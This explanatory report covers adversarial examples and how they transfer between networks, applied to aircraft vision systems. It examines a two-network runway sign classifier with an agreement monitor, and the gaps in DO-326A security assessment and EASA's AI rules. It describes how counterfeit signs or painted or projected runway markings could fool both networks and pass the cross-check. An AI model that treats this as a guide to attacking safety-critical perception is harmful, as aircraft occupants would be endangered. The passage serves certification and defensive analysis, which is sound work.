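Networks can share weaknesses even when their designs and training images differ. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fooled others that had different structures or were trained on a separate part of the same image collection. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker build examples using a substitute network, without access to the real one. The altered objects that Cao and colleagues tested on self-driving algorithms also often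 transferred.

A cross-check makes the attacker's task harder because both networks have to make the same mistake. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that examples designed only to cause some error transferred easily between image classifiers, but examples designed to produce a particular wrong label rarely did. Designing each example against several networks at once made the chosen label transfer much more often. Two different networks therefore offer real protection against an attacker who has studied only one of them, but less against an attacker who has prepared for both.

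None of these studies tested two runway networks. A false runway outline may mislead both networks without needing transfer, because it looks like a runway. The better each network is at recognizing runways, the more likely they are to agree on a convincing false one.

The closest aviation example is a system that reads airport signs. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, designed it to warn the crew or apply the brakes if an aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. They chose two networks that differed in many ways:

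- One used a fast single-stage design, and the other first proposed possible sign locations and then examined them.
- One learned from images made with the FlightGear simulator, and the other from X-Plane images.
- Different people built them with different programming languages and software tools.

A monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same type of sign in about the same place. It measures the match as intersection over union, the area where the networks' bounding boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The average match on the FlightGear test images was 0.66. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, but the distribution it describes has a standard deviation of about 0.15.) The team set the minimum match at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time.

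That threshold is quite loose. Two boxes of equal size would pass even if one were shifted sideways by half its width. For a 45 m wide runway seen head-on, that shift is about 23 m, enough to put an aircraft at the runway's edge. The threshold may be acceptable for signs, but a landing monitor would need a much stricter one.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that this design allows two networks developed to DAL D to form a system that meets DAL C. Their justification for five of the 23 certification objectives they analyzed relies on the two-network design. Some of these five are hard to apply to any neural network, such as tracing each part of the design back to a written requirement. If the networks share more weaknesses than expected, the justification for all five is weaker.

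The paper reports how often the networks agree, but not how often they agree on a wrong answer. The argument depends on the second figure, which is hard to measure. If each network independently misread 1 percent of images, both would misread 1 in 10,000. Finding ten such images would require testing about 100,000 labeled images, and the paper's table linking images to requirements covers only 552.

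Both networks also receive images from the same forward camera, so a dirty lens or an altered sign affects both. Their training sets share the same written requirements, including the same three airports and four types of weather. Dmitriev and colleagues did not test attacks, but someone who put up a well-made counterfeit sign could expect both networks to read it the same way, in which case the monitor would accept the result.

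### Security assessment without failure rates

Aviation has a separate process for deliberate interference. The main documents are DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), which sets out the process, and DO-356A (ED-203A), which describes the methods. They keep the severity classes of safety assessment but do not require an estimate of how often attacks happen.

The assessor first identifies the systems that need protection and everyone and everything that can exchange data with them. The assessor then works out how an attacker could get from an entry point to a dangerous effect, and rates how difficult each route would be. The rating depends on the knowledge, equipment and access required, and on how long the opportunity lasts. The more severe the effect, the more difficult the attack must be for the risk to be acceptable. If the attack is too easy, the designer adds protection and assesses the route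 again.

Rating the difficulty of an attack suits dissimilar redundancy better than a fault tree does. The designer can account for the extra equipment, access and timing an attacker needs to defeat a second channel, without having to invent a probability of attack. But the ratings depend on judgment, and an attack can become easier when equipment gets cheaper or someone publishes a method.

The process covers only "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a narrower scope than its name suggests. This includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. An intruder who changes the runway database is clearly within scope, while someone who repaints the runway appears to be outside it. A projected image is harder to classify. The light entering the lens might count as forged data under a broad reading, but the attacker does not need unauthorized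 access to any aircraft computer or network.

Both assessments can therefore omit a painted runway, because the safety assessment excludes deliberate acts and the security assessment excludes physical ones.

Existing safety practice offers ways to close this gap without estimating how often attacks happen. The FAA accepts that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability for some evacuation scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for the equipment. It also considers crew errors infeasible to quantify. When safety depends on the crew responding to a warning, the manufacturer must verify that the warning appears and that the crew will recognize it and can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

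A regulator could extend the single-failure rule to an altered scene. The manufacturer would assume that the markings are false, regardless of how likely that is, and show that the aircraft can still avoid a catastrophe. Two networks sharing a camera would probably fail this test. A camera checked against an accurate radio reference could pass, as long as the aircraft could also respond safely when the two disagree. The manufacturer would still need to assess separately an attacker who can interfere with both the camera and the radio reference.

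### AI rules in late 2026

Regulators are still developing the rules for learned systems. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

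Monitoring is a large part of EASA's approach. In its 2024 concept paper, which preceded the proposal, EASA asks manufacturers to monitor whether a network's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and whether its outputs stay within performance limits. It also asks them to identify security risks specific to machine learning. Like similar monitors described earlier, both kinds of monitoring could miss a clean false runway.

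EASA has been more cautious about independence than Dmitriev and colleagues. Its concept papers rule out lowering the assurance level of individual items within a machine-learning component until the industry has more experience. If two networks in one system count as such items, a manufacturer could not combine two DAL D networks to reach DAL C. It might be able to if EASA treated the networks as separate components.

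The planned industry standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), comes from a joint group of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE that has worked on standards for airborne machine learning since 2019. In 2023, Dmitriev and colleagues expected completion and acceptance to take several more years. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the group has published the final standard, what that standard requires for monitoring and independence, or whether EASA has adopted its proposal. A manufacturer therefore cannot yet assume that two different networks will earn credit as independent channels.
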